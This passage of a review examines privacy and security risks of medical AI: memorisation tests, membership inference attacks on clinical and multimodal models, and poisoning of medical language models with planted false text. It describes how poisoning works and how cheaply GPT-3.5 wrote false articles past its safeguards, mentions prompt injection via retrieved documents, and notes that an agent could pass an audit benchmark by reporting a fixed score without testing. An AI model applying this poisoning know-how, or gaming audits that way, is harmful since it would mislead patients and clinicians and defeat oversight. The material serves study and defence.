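Some models process patient histories as sequences of codes for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory results, separated by markers for the time between them. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (NeurIPS 2025), Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues applied six tests, T1 to T6, to one such model, EHRMamba2, trained on the public MIMIC-IV records.

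It defines generative memorisation in terms of a prompt p, made up of codes, and a continuation s, which the model generates by choosing the most probable code at each step. The model has memorised the sequence if p followed by s is part of a training record x. This definition requires an exact match, but the tests use looser measures.

T1 compares generated histories with the real ones. It counts two drugs for the same condition as similar and penalises events that occur at the wrong time. More information in the prompt generally brought the output closer to the patient's real history. But the closest matches were short sequences of routine laboratory tests, mostly with normal results, so a close match did not necessarily reveal anything sensitive.

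T2 tests specifically for sensitive diagnoses in the model's output. The researchers removed any codes directly related to the diagnosis from the prompt, generated many continuations and flagged the patient if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30 per cent of them. EHRMamba2's only demographic input is age.

| Sensitive diagnosis | AUC from age alone | AUC with 10 codes | AUC with 50 codes | Affected patients flagged with 50 codes |
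|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 1.8% |
| Substance abuse | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 8.4% |
| Mental health | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 11.4% |

Given age alone, the model performed near chance and flagged nobody. Given fifty codes, it reached AUCs of 0.72 to 0.75 but still missed most affected patients at the 30 per cent threshold. An AUC of 0.75 could also come entirely from clinical inference, since fifty codes reveal a good deal about someone's health.

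Two further tests found little evidence of leakage. T3 trains a separate classifier to predict sensitive diagnoses from the model's internal representation of a patient, and the classifier performed close to chance. T4 is a membership inference test, and its scores for patients inside and outside the training data did not differ significantly.

### How T5 and T6 separate memory from medicine

T2 flagged one patient with a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, for whom the model predicted HIV in more than 30 per cent of continuations. Tonekaboni and colleagues consider this reasonable because low counts are common in people with HIV. Another flagged patient, a 48-year-old with a history of falls, had been transferred to an emergency department and discharged soon afterwards. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31 per cent of continuations, although the researchers saw no clear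 sign of it in the prompt. A doctor might disagree, since heavy drinking is a well-known cause of falls. The case is suspicious, but T2 alone cannot show whether the model memorised the patient's data.

T5 changes a personal detail and keeps the clinical information the same. If the age changes from 48 to 52 and the CD8 count stays low, a model that relies on the count should still predict HIV. If a prediction of alcohol abuse appears at 48 but not at 47 or 49, the model has probably memorised one patient's data. In the paper's two illustrated cases, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the predictions held at similar ages, which suggests the model learned a general pattern. The alcohol prediction became less likely at much older ages, but that could reflect a real difference between age groups. The paper does not specify whether the alcohol case was the patient with falls.

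To check that T5 can detect memorisation, the researchers built a toy model with a planted memory. The model always produced a 9, which was otherwise rare, after a sequence beginning with the digits 0 and 1. Changing the first digit reduced the share of outputs with a 9 from 100 per cent to about 2.5 per cent. A memory in a real model may depend on several details at once, and a test that changes only the age could miss it.

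T6 tests for leaks concentrated in small groups, whose members are easier to identify. The researchers prompted the model with a patient's age and a diagnosis or procedure code that occurred only once in the training data. If the model responded with a sensitive diagnosis medically unrelated to that code, it would probably have memorised the diagnosis. The two most concerning prompts contained codes for sedative dependence and a mild manic episode. Both codes strongly suggest the sensitive category by themselves, so these results are weak evidence of memorisation. T2 flagged no patients aged 85 or over.

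### How a model can link a scan to a name

In a multimodal model, the image is part of the context for every word. If a report in the training data contains "Ana Ruiz", the model can lower its loss by linking that name to the features of her X-ray, such as the outline of her heart or an old rib fracture. If a user later uploads the same X-ray without a name, the model might output hers. Another X-ray of Ana might also produce her name if its features were similar enough. A benchmark for machine unlearning deliberately creates such links using invented names.

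A model that outputs a patient's correct name may have read it from the image rather than memorised it. A proper test would have to cover any writing on the image, then compare the model's answer with that of a model that had not trained on the patient's data.

### Image generators that copy training scans

Researchers have studied copying more closely in models that generate medical images. Most of these are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from training images and then generate new images from pure noise. When the training set is small, the model can reduce its errors by learning to turn noise back into particular training images.

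In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) trained generators on heart CT, knee MRI, brain MRI and chest X-rays. The training sets ranged from 242 CT scans to 10,000 X-rays. They produced as many images from each generator as its training set contained, then searched for copies using a program that recognises them even after rotation or a change in contrast. On average, the generators had memorised 37.2 per cent of the training images, and 68.7 per cent of the generated images were copies.

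The copy detector had some false alarms. It flagged 32.6 per cent of the X-rays used in training as memorised, but also about 6 per cent of X-rays that the generators had not been trained on. Two experts graded 50 of the detected X-ray copies, and each rejected six. They classed most of the rest as copies with small differences, such as missing blood vessels. Such copies may still be enough to identify someone. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) cites research that matched brain MRI scans to the right person with 100 per cent accuracy.

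Training on more images reduced the share memorised but increased the number. When Dar and colleagues increased the X-ray training set from 5,000 to 20,000 images and kept the number of epochs the same, the share memorised fell from more than half to 17.7 per cent, while the number rose from about 2,700 to 3,500. Randomly flipping and slightly rotating the X-rays during training was more effective, reducing the share in the 10,000-image set from 32.6 to 5.6 per cent.

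Those generators took no text input. Dombrowski and Kainz (2026), in *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging*, studied generators that do, including one trained on 38,493 chest X-rays and their report summaries from MIMIC-CXR. They inserted small artificial features into some of the X-rays and later prompted the generator with the matching summaries. A feature inserted into one X-ray never reappeared, although perfect copying would have produced it 10 times. A feature inserted into 20 X-rays with unusual summaries appeared 195 times, compared with 200 for perfect copying, and in 180 of those cases the generator had copied a whole training image. When the summary was common, the same number of repeats produced no copies.

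The blanks left by de-identification may contribute to memorisation. *The Devil is in the Prompts* (Dutt, 2025) examined RadEdit, an X-ray generator whose training data included MIMIC-CXR. Some reports made it produce nearly the same image every time, a sign of memorisation. In the reports with the strongest signs, the row of underscores that replaces a removed identifier had more influence than any other token. Deleting it from the prompt barely increased the variety of the images, so the fix would have to come before training. Dutt recommends varying the marker, which also supports using realistic surrogates instead of uniform blanks. The study inferred memorisation from the lack of variety without matching the images to training scans, so its evidence is less direct than that of Dombrowski and Kainz.

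These experiments go from text to image, while a multimodal model goes from image to text. They make it plausible that a distinctive scan could lead a model to reproduce a distinctive report. Li and colleagues tested only text, and EHRMamba2 processes only codes. None of these results shows how often a scan would elicit a report, or how often a deployed model such as MedGemma 2 would name a patient from a scan. Aroua and colleagues also point to a lack of standard benchmarks for PHI leaks.

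### How much an attacker needs to know

There is a good case that the practical risk is low. Tonekaboni and colleagues cite earlier work in which basic probes failed to extract patient details from a language model trained on clinical notes. In their own tests, EHRMamba2 revealed no sensitive diagnoses when given only a patient's age. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the paper's authors, argues in MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI* that an attacker who needs the dates and values of a dozen laboratory tests poses very little additional risk, because that person already has access to the patient's record. Aroua and colleagues add that leaks in deployed systems come more from the surrounding software, for instance when an assistant carries one patient's details into another patient's session.

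The argument is strongest for long prompts. The 28 per cent rate in the Yale experiment required 500 tokens of the patient's own record, which few outsiders would have. But 50 tokens is only about 35 words, which an employer or a relative might have from a single letter. It is also only slightly reassuring that basic probes failed, since a more determined attacker would use better ones. Li and colleagues did not attempt worst-case attacks, so their rates may understate what such an attacker could extract.

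Ghassemi also assumes that the attacker already has information of the kind they want, but an attacker can start with only a scan. Someone who finds Ana's X-ray in a published case report doesn't know her name, and a model that supplied it would let them find everything else published under it. Tonekaboni made a related point to MIT News, that patients with unique conditions are easy to pick out even in de-identified data. A single leaked detail could be enough to identify them.

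## Telling whether a patient's data was used for training

Membership inference can reveal that a model was trained on a patient's record even if the model never reproduces any of it. The best tests on small diagnostic models can identify some patients whose records were in the training data almost with certainty, but most tests on language models and multimodal models do little better than guessing. Some of the stronger results there probably come from unfair comparisons.

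### Why membership can reveal a diagnosis

If everyone in a model's training data had the same disease, showing that a patient's data was used for training reveals that patient's diagnosis. Knolle and colleagues give the example of a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. The blood results alone do not show that a person has cancer, but someone who obtains them and can show that the model was trained on them learns the diagnosis. Being in the training data of a general chest X-ray model reveals little about a person, because hospitals X-ray all sorts of people.

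To tell whether a patient's data was used for training, an attacker would need access to the model, a copy of the patient's record and their own models trained on similar data, according to the Technical University of Munich's statement *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026). The record might come from a cyberattack. In a hypothetical case in the statement, a person who has recovered from cancer applies for extra health insurance years later. The insurer has learned indirectly that a tumour model was trained on the applicant's data, and it charges a higher premium without explaining why.

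Many medical records already state the diagnosis, so the risk is greatest when the record looks harmless, like a blood test. An attack can also work with an incomplete record. Knolle and colleagues simulated attackers who knew only basic facts about an emergency department visit, such as the patient's age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. These attacks were generally less accurate, but some patients remained highly exposed.

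Auditors also use membership inference for legitimate purposes. A hospital could check whether a developer trained on records that its licence excluded, and a regulator could check whether machine unlearning had worked. *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)* (2026) lists copyright and data removal among the uses of membership inference. Auditors may have information that attackers lack, such as the model's weights or a list of records that the developer admits using.

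### A test between two hypotheses

Models are usually a little more confident about records they trained on. Suppose an attacker has an X-ray of Ana Ruiz, the invented patient, and wants to know whether a diagnostic model trained on it. The null hypothesis is that it did not. The attacker trains reference models, some with the X-ray and some without, to find out how confident the model would be in each case.

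The attacker converts each model's confidence p in the correct diagnosis to ln(p / (1 − p)). This stretches out the values near 0 and 1, so that a bell curve fits the converted values reasonably well. Suppose the converted values average 1.0 (a confidence of about 73 per cent) for models trained without Ana's X-ray and 3.33 (about 97 per cent) for models trained with it, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1.

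If the target model is 95 per cent confident, its converted value is 2.94. At that point the "trained" curve is about six times as high as the "not trained" curve, which favours membership. An attacker who initially put the probability of membership at 50 per cent would raise it to 86 per cent, while one who started at 1 per cent would raise it to only about 6 per cent. The attack requires a single query to the target model, which would look like ordinary use.

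With bell curves, a record's AUC (the chance that the model trained on it is the more confident one) has a simple formula:

AUC = Φ((mean_in − mean_out) / √(var_in + var_out)),

where "in" refers to models trained on the record, "out" refers to the others, and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The formula works because the difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, with a variance equal to the sum of theirs. In Ana's case, the means are 2.33 apart and both variances are 1, so the AUC is Φ(2.33 / √2) = Φ(1.65) = 0.95. If the means were only 0.2 apart, it would be Φ(0.14) = 0.56, barely better than guessing.

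### Measuring the risk for each patient

Knolle and colleagues estimated a score for every patient in seven medical datasets, whereas earlier studies usually attacked one model and calculated a single AUC for all the records.

| Dataset | Records used | Patients | What the models predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,313 chest X-rays | 64,539 | 14 chest conditions |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays | 65,379 | 14 chest conditions |
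| Fitzpatrick 17k | 16,523 skin photographs | unknown | benign, malignant or no growth |
| FairVision | 28,542 images of the retina | 28,542 | eye diseases |
| EMBED | 360,159 mammograms | 19,429 | breast density |
| PTB-XL | 21,799 electrocardiograms | 18,869 | heart conditions |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 emergency visits | 201,213 | admission to hospital |

For each dataset, the researchers trained 200 target models, each on a random half of the patients, so about 100 models had trained on any given patient. Each model trained on either all of a patient's records or none of them. In the main experiments, the researchers used small networks with about 1.5 million weights and took steps to prevent overfitting, because overfitting makes membership easier to detect.

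A patient's score was the highest AUC among their records, because identifying any one record as training data is enough to show that the patient's data was used. Taking the highest AUC slightly inflates the lower scores. With 100 models trained on a record and 100 trained without it, the AUC of a record that leaks nothing has a standard error of about 0.04. EMBED has about 19 mammograms per patient, and the highest of 19 such AUCs would average roughly 0.58 by chance, but chance could not plausibly produce a score close to 1.0.

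In every dataset, the AUC for all records was close to 0.5, but a small group of patients had AUCs near 1.0. A group that small can barely change the average. If one patient in a hundred has an AUC of 0.99 and everyone else has 0.50, the mean is 0.505. Researchers often also report how many members an attack finds at a very low false-positive rate, such as one in 10,000. Knolle and colleagues found that this measure missed the problem too, and recommend that audits report results for each patient.

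### Larger models and smaller groups

The share of highly exposed patients, meaning those with an AUC of 0.95 or more, rose steeply with what the researchers call model capacity. On Fitzpatrick 17k, the smallest network in the comparison left no patients this exposed, and a larger network of the same kind left about 1 in 10,000. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, left 1 in 1,000 this exposed with images of 64 × 64 pixels. The same kind of transformer left 1 in 10 this exposed with images of 128 × 128 pixels.

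The first of those increases amounts to only one or two photographs, and the last came with more detailed images as well as more computation. Fitzpatrick 17k also has no patient identifiers, so each "patient" is one photograph. The researchers reused training settings they had chosen for a small network, and better-tuned transformers might leak less. But a rise to 1 in 10 is too large to dismiss. The larger models were also much better at diagnosing skin conditions, so a developer would have good reason to choose them. The risk also rose on CheXpert, though from a lower level, and the transformers were worse at diagnosis on that dataset than the smaller networks.

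Knolle and colleagues connect the results to a theory of why models memorise. According to the theory, a model must fit unusual training records individually to do well on unusual new cases. Accuracy would then require some loss of privacy, particularly for rare diseases.

The most exposed records came disproportionately from small groups. The researchers compared the 1 per cent of records with the highest AUCs against the full dataset. In MIMIC-IV-ED, patients insured through Medicaid, the American programme for people on low incomes, appeared 126 per cent more often than expected. Black patients appeared 31 per cent more often, and patients with cancer 18 per cent more often. In EMBED, mammograms with findings suspicious for cancer were almost 13 times as common as expected, although the models were trained only to predict breast density and never received those findings.

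Group size explains only part of this, because across all the comparisons it correlated only weakly to moderately with a group's share of the exposed records. Some groups also overlap. Extremely dense breasts were heavily over-represented among the exposed mammograms, and the researchers think differences in breast density probably distort their comparison of racial groups in EMBED.

### An attack on public models, and a defence

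Training 200 models is a way to measure risk, but a real attacker could use far less computation. Knolle and colleagues attacked two chest X-ray models from the public software library TorchXRayVision, one trained on CheXpert and the other on MIMIC-CXR. Their only reference model was a third from the library, trained on Spanish X-rays, so they trained no models themselves and the attack could run on an ordinary computer. They tested 25,000 records from each dataset. The attack's AUC was 0.61 for the CheXpert model and 0.65 for the MIMIC-CXR model.

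These two figures should be read cautiously because the members and non-members came from different hospitals. For the CheXpert model, every member was a Stanford X-ray and every non-member was from Boston, so a test could score above 0.5 just by detecting differences between the hospitals' images. Knolle and colleagues acknowledge the difference and argue that a real attacker would face one too. However, an attacker with a stolen scan will often know which hospital took it, and would want to know which of that hospital's patients were in the data. The 200-model experiments are stronger evidence because they compare models trained with and without the same patient's data.

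The researchers also tested differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change the trained model. They trained models on PTB-XL and EMBED at several levels of protection, set by a value called epsilon. A smaller epsilon means stronger protection, and the patients' scores fell as epsilon fell. At the strongest level, an epsilon of 1, some patients still had scores above the maximum that the guarantee allows for a single record. This was possible because the guarantee covered one record at a time and these patients had contributed several. Protecting them fully would require a guarantee for each patient. In Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, Knolle says that hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted differential privacy.

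The study used only classifiers, which choose among fixed answers, and no language models. The same kind of attack can work on models that generate text, but the study did not measure how well.

### Why language models are harder to test

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons why it is hard to tell whether a document was in a model's pretraining data. A model trained with a single pass through a huge dataset may retain little of any one document. Documents outside the training data can also share many phrases with documents inside it, as radiology reports often do, which makes the two groups hard to distinguish.

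Fine-tuning uses less data and often repeats it, so it should leave clearer traces. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested Llemr, a language model that answers questions about patients' hospital records. Its developers had fine-tuned it on question-and-answer pairs about patients in MIMIC-IV, a de-identified collection of such records. The researchers ran three kinds of attack using 10,000 pairs from the official training set and 10,000 from the official test set.

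The simplest attack used the model's loss on the answer, which should be lower for pairs in the training data (members) than for other pairs (non-members). The loss averaged 1.96 for members and 2.22 for non-members, but the two groups overlapped so much that the AUC was only 0.54. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of non-members, the attack caught 1.46 per cent of members, or 146 correct identifications and 100 false ones on this test set.

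A second attack first reworded each question and answer, since an outsider is unlikely to have the exact text. The AUC was again 0.54, so this weak signal evidently did not require exact wording, although a stronger signal might depend on it more. The third attack, Min-K%, uses only the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability, on the theory that a model will assign a higher probability to a rare name or drug if it was in its training data. Its AUC was between 0.51 and 0.52, and a refined version reached 0.55.

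An attacker could not learn much about a particular patient from such results. But they are averages over thousands of question-and-answer pairs, and similar averages hid the exposed patients in the study of classifiers. A few Llemr patients could be highly exposed without noticeably raising the overall AUC. Nemecek and colleagues present the work as preliminary, and they did not train reference models.

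### Looking at gradients instead of answers

In June 2026, Zhihao Zhu and colleagues introduced GradAudit, a test for multimodal models that uses the weights as well as the output. For any image and its text, an auditor can calculate a gradient, which describes how each weight would have to change to reduce the loss on that sample. Because training has already adjusted the weights to fit the training samples, the researchers expected the gradients of those samples to point in similar directions and the gradients of other samples to be more erratic.

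The auditor starts with a reference set of samples whose membership is known. The gradients form large tables of numbers, which GradAudit cuts into rows and columns. For each of these slices, it averages the gradients of the known training samples to get a typical direction. It then measures how closely each reference sample matches that direction, using the cosine of the angle between them. If known members do not match a slice clearly better than known non-members, GradAudit discards the slice. The score of a new sample x is the average match over the slices that remain:

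score(x) = average over kept slices k of cos(gₖ(x), ḡₖ),

where gₖ(x) is the sample's gradient in slice k and ḡₖ is the typical direction for training samples. A score above a chosen threshold counts as evidence of membership.

GradAudit therefore needs the model's weights and some confirmed training samples, so it suits an internal audit or a court-ordered inspection better than an outside attack. Its default reference set has 200 samples. GradAudit does not need the developer's exact prompt, since five differently worded prompts gave nearly identical results on LLaVA-Med.

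The researchers compared the test with ten others in seven settings, each with 1,000 examples that had been used for training and 1,000 that had not. COCO contains everyday photographs, FashionGen contains pictures of clothes, and MedTrinity contains medical images and text.

| Model | Members | Non-members | Best other test (AUC) | GradAudit (AUC) | Members GradAudit caught at a 5% false-positive rate |
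|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | PMC-OA | ROCO | 0.609 | 0.665 | 23.8% |
| PubmedCLIP | ROCO | ROCO | 0.616 | 0.810 | 26.3% |
| BLIP-ITM | COCO | COCO | 0.593 | 0.872 | 49.2% |
| LLaVA-Med | PMC-OA | ROCO | 0.639 | 0.661 | 13.5% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | COCO | COCO | 0.513 | 0.637 | 21.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, fine-tuned | MedTrinity | MedTrinity | 0.778 | 0.801 | 14.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, fine-tuned | FashionGen | FashionGen | 0.909 | 0.927 | 66.8% |

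GradAudit had the highest AUC in every setting, and most of the other tests were close to chance in most settings. However, its lead was small on the two medical models that generate text. On LLaVA-Med, it was about two points ahead of a test that uses only the output. On the version of Qwen2-VL fine-tuned on MedTrinity, the tests that use the output scored below 0.6. A test that measures only the size of the gradient scored 0.778, so most of GradAudit's gain over them came from having access to the weights.

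Both versions of Qwen2-VL were trained for five passes over only 1,000 samples. That resembles a hospital adapting a general model to its own small archive, where membership would be easier to detect than in the model's original pretraining data. Larger models leaked more here too. On MedTrinity, GradAudit's AUC rose from 0.80 for the model with 2 billion weights to 0.88 for the one with 7 billion. With the smaller model, however, GradAudit identified only about one member in seven at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent.

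### Does the test recognise the pair?

An auditor of a multimodal model may want to know whether it was trained on a scan paired with a particular report, because that pairing could connect an unnamed image to a person. Zhihao Zhu and colleagues tested whether GradAudit could detect training pairs in BLIP-ITM, a model that matches everyday photographs with captions. They shuffled the captions of its training images, so that every image and caption had been in the training data but the new pairs had not. GradAudit separated the original pairs from the shuffled ones with an AUC of 0.855.

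A shuffled caption is also wrong about its picture, and a model might respond to the mismatch without remembering anything. GradAudit also compared the shuffled pairs with correct pairs that the model had not trained on, and the AUC was only 0.610. If the mismatch were the whole explanation, the AUC should have been close to 0.855. The test therefore seems to detect some memory of the pairs, at least for everyday photographs. The researchers did not repeat it with scans and reports.

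Using wrong captions for comparison is a bigger problem in the paper's case study. The researchers applied GradAudit to 810 captioned frames from Studio Ghibli films and estimated that LLaVA-Med had trained on 91 per cent of them. Two other tests gave 31 and 24 per cent, and the true figure is unknown. They had no frames that were confirmed to be outside the training data, so they compared each frame's own caption with wrong captions. A model that had never trained on the frames could also have produced a high estimate if it could match captions to pictures.

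### When members and non-members come from different places

To measure how well a membership test works, researchers need records that were in the training data and comparable records that were not. Developers rarely publish a matching set of unused records, so researchers often use records from a later year or another dataset instead. A test can then score well by picking up differences between the years or datasets, even if it can't detect whether a record was used for training.

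Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *OpenLVLM-MIA*, examined a widely used benchmark for testing whether an image was in a multimodal model's training data. In one half of the benchmark, the training images are photographs from before 2014 and the other images are photographs from 2024 or later. A simple classifier that saw only the images separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.949. The researchers then built a fairer benchmark of 6,000 images. They trained their own multimodal model on public data, so they knew exactly which images it had seen, and they chose unseen images from similar sources and the same period. On this benchmark, leading tests fell to about 0.5, which is chance level.

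*Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models* (Hongyu Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from the developers of GradAudit, reports the same flaw. The group also ran membership tests on two sets of images that had both been in the training data. A sound test should have scored 0.5 because the sets did not differ in membership, but one test scored 0.91.

Text benchmarks have the same weakness. *SoK* (2024) found strong differences between members and non-members in all six text datasets it examined, and *FiMMIA* (2025) found them in most of the recent text and image benchmarks it checked. Matching the two groups on average may not be enough. Unusual records matter most in medicine, and *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) warns that such records can still reveal which group they belong to.

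This makes GradAudit's results for LLaVA-Med and BiomedCLIP hard to interpret. Their members came from PMC-OA and their non-members from ROCO. GradAudit learns from examples to identify members, so it could have learned to recognise PMC-OA images instead, which would inflate the AUC. But ROCO draws on the same archive of journal articles, and if some of its images were in the models' training data, the true AUC would be higher than reported. The results for PubmedCLIP and for Qwen2-VL on MedTrinity are more reliable because members and non-members came from the same dataset.

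### Testing many images at once

Hongyu Zhu and colleagues identify three situations in which membership tests on multimodal models can work even with fair comparisons: the model was fine-tuned with several passes over the data, the auditor has the exact text that accompanied the image in training, or the auditor tests a set of images together. A hospital has its original reports, so it has an advantage over most auditors in the second situation unless the developer had a language model rewrite those reports.

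*DistractMIA* (Tang, Zhu and Yang, 2026) applies the third idea to LLaVA-Med using only the model's text output. It adds a distracting object, such as a red circle, to an image and asks the model several times to describe the result. Descriptions of training images should change less and mention the object less often. The AUC was 0.692 for single medical images. Averaging the scores of 10 images that were either all in the training data or all outside it raised the AUC to 0.954, and averaging 30 raised it to 0.999.

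The increase is about what we would expect from averaging. Averaging n independent scores leaves the gap between the two means unchanged but divides each variance by n. An AUC of 0.692 for one image would rise to about 0.94 for 10 images and 0.997 for 30. A hospital with thousands of scans could therefore tell clearly whether its archive was used for training, even though the same test is nearly useless for one patient.

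Averaging also strengthens any other difference between the two groups. If the non-members differ slightly in source or style, a large enough set will separate the groups perfectly whether or not the model has memorized anything. Tang and colleagues tested general models on the benchmark whose groups a classifier can separate without the model. For LLaVA-Med they used PMC-OA images, and they note that LLaVA-Med's exact training data are not fully available, which makes it difficult to be sure that the non-members were absent from training. The 0.999 result is promising, but an auditor should not yet rely on it to accuse a developer.

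### AI agents as privacy auditors

Few hospitals employ anyone who can write these tests. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) examined whether AI agents could do the work. Each agent received a clinical prediction model, a patient dataset and written instructions for four security tests, including membership inference. The agent had to write and run the code itself and then file a report, using at most 40 commands.

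Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 runs correctly. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed 11 correctly. In five of its seven failures it never submitted a report, in one it submitted an empty file, and in one it combined four correct results incorrectly. Claude needed about 25 minutes to audit all six clinical models in the study, and its 18 runs cost about $12 in total.

The study is good evidence that agents can carry out a detailed audit plan, but weaker evidence that they can find a privacy leak. The instructions outlined each algorithm. The clinical models, which predicted breast cancer or death in intensive care from tables of numbers, were also simple and leaked almost nothing. Eniolade scored resistance to membership inference from 0 to 1, where 1 means the attack did no better than guessing. The correct answers ranged from 0.965 to 1.000 and the marking scheme accepted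 anything within 0.10, so an agent that reported 1.0 every time without running the test would have passed that part.

Language-model agents can also help design the tests. In *AutoMIA*, they propose new ways of measuring membership, write and run the code, and save the results for later attempts. They can explore many more designs than a human team could. This makes fair benchmarks more important, because an automated search for high scores could easily find a way to tell two datasets apart without detecting membership.

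Retraining is likely to be the main computational burden in auditing a multimodal model patient by patient. Knolle and colleagues leave generative models to future work partly for this reason. For a small fine-tuned model, the computing time may already be manageable. Fine-tuning Qwen2-VL for the GradAudit experiments typically took two to three hours on one graphics processor, so 200 versions would take 400 to 600 hours. Knolle and colleagues report about 900 hours of computing on a similar processor for their own study. Repeating a full pretraining run 200 times would take far too much computation, so an audit of that stage would need a less demanding approximation.

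## Poisoning training data with false medical text

Ordinary training treats false text the same as true text, so an attacker who plants enough false medical text in the training data can change the answers a model gives patients and doctors. In experiments, small amounts have been enough, and testing the models on standard medical exam questions has mostly failed to reveal the change. Those experiments used text-only models, but the language model inside a multimodal model can learn false claims in the same way.

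### What an attacker can reach

The open web is the easiest target because anyone can publish on it. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text widely used to train language models. They classed seven of its 22 parts as vulnerable to planted text, including Common Crawl (a copy of web pages of unverified origin) and YouTube subtitles. They classed Wikipedia as stable because volunteers police it, but noted that a false edit could survive if someone timed it to coincide with a download of the site.

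The researchers searched The Pile for 60 medical topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. TechSpot reports that they found more than 14 million references. Most came from PubMed's papers and abstracts, but about 27.4 per cent came from The Pile's unmoderated parts (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*). Depression and stroke were among the most common topics and individual drugs among the rarest, so an attacker writing about a drug would have fewer accurate passages to compete with.

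Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than web collections, but it is harder for an attacker to add data to them. Developers often buy this data from outside contractors, one of whom could be an attacker. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) notes that researchers have studied the feasibility of this route less than that of web poisoning. For shared datasets, *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu et al., 2026) recommends that developers document how they sourced, selected and filtered all their training data.

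An attacker can also publish a finished model that already contains the false content. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) calls an attack model poisoning when the attacker controls the training procedure, and data poisoning when the victim does the training. Goh and colleagues also count direct changes to a model's weights as model poisoning. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes a demonstration of this kind, in which researchers edited an open model to spread misinformation and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

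At least one real campaign has tried to influence chatbots through the open web, although its subject was politics. A Moscow-based network called Pravda published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Lawfare reports that when the monitoring company NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on the network's false claims, the chatbots repeated the claims a third of the time, often citing Pravda pages. The citations suggest that the chatbots found many of these pages through web search, so the test is weak evidence that the campaign had poisoned their training data. For medical tools that look up documents, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that malicious instructions hidden in those documents are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data.

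### How false text changes an answer

Ibuprofen can cause dangerous bleeding in people who take warfarin, a blood thinner. Suppose a model's training text includes t passages that warn against the combination and f passages that call it safe. If the passages are otherwise alike, the training loss is lowest when the model gives the false version a probability of

p = f / (f + t).

With 1,000 true passages and 10 false ones, p is about 1 per cent. If an attacker adds 500 more false passages, p rises to 34 per cent. For a rare drug with only 50 true passages, 50 false ones would raise p to 50 per cent. Real models don't follow the formula exactly because they generalise across different wordings, but it gives a rough estimate of how many false passages an attacker would need.

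It also suggests why a poisoned model can keep its general skill. The planted passages contain nothing false about fractures or grammar, and the model still learns those subjects correctly from the rest of the training text. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*. They inserted false biomedical facts by editing 1.1 per cent of a model's weights instead of its data. The false facts then appeared in the model's answers, while its performance on other biomedical tasks held up.

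### The simulated attack on The Pile

Alber and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write the false articles, and its safeguards did not prevent this. Generating 50,000 articles, averaging 600 tokens each, cost less than $100. According to NYU Langone, the hospital where the senior researcher on Alber's team works, one article described an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

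The researchers first trained seven models with 1.3 billion weights on 31.4 billion tokens each. One was a clean baseline. In the training data for each of the other six, false articles about one of the three medical fields replaced 0.5 or 1 per cent of the tokens. Even 0.5 per cent is a large amount, since it equals 157 million tokens, or the length of about 260,000 articles. Later experiments used much smaller shares and included models with 4 billion weights, trained on 104.7 billion tokens.

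To measure harm, the researchers gave each model short openings about a condition's symptoms, risks, treatment or diagnosis and let it continue the text. They referred to each condition by a randomly chosen synonym. Clinicians then read hundreds of passages from both clean and poisoned models and judged whether each could harm a patient. The models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the test measured how they continued a text, not how a finished medical assistant would answer a question.

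The heavily poisoned models produced more harmful text both on the targeted topics and on other medical topics. The researchers then reduced the share of poisoned data to find the smallest that still had a measurable effect, which was 0.001 per cent in a test on a 4-billion-parameter model with false text about vaccines. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the paper as equating this share to one million tokens in 100 billion, or 2,000 articles. At the reported price, these articles would cost less than five dollars in total.

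At that share, harmful answers increased by 4.8 per cent. This is presumably a rise in percentage points, because a relative rise that small would be undetectable in a few hundred passages. TechSpot separately reports that more than 7 per cent of answers at the same share contained incorrect information. If both figures describe the same comparison, the clean model gave harmful answers a little over 2 per cent of the time.

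The result at 0.001 per cent is fairly fragile. Carew, a physician who summarised the study, gives a P value of 0.038, which means chance would produce a difference at least this large about 4 per cent of the time if there were no real effect. The researchers also tried several shares of poisoned data and reported the lowest that passed the usual 5 per cent threshold, which weakens a borderline result. The harm at higher shares is better established. Carew also notes that the study used only one training dataset.

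### Why the exams missed it

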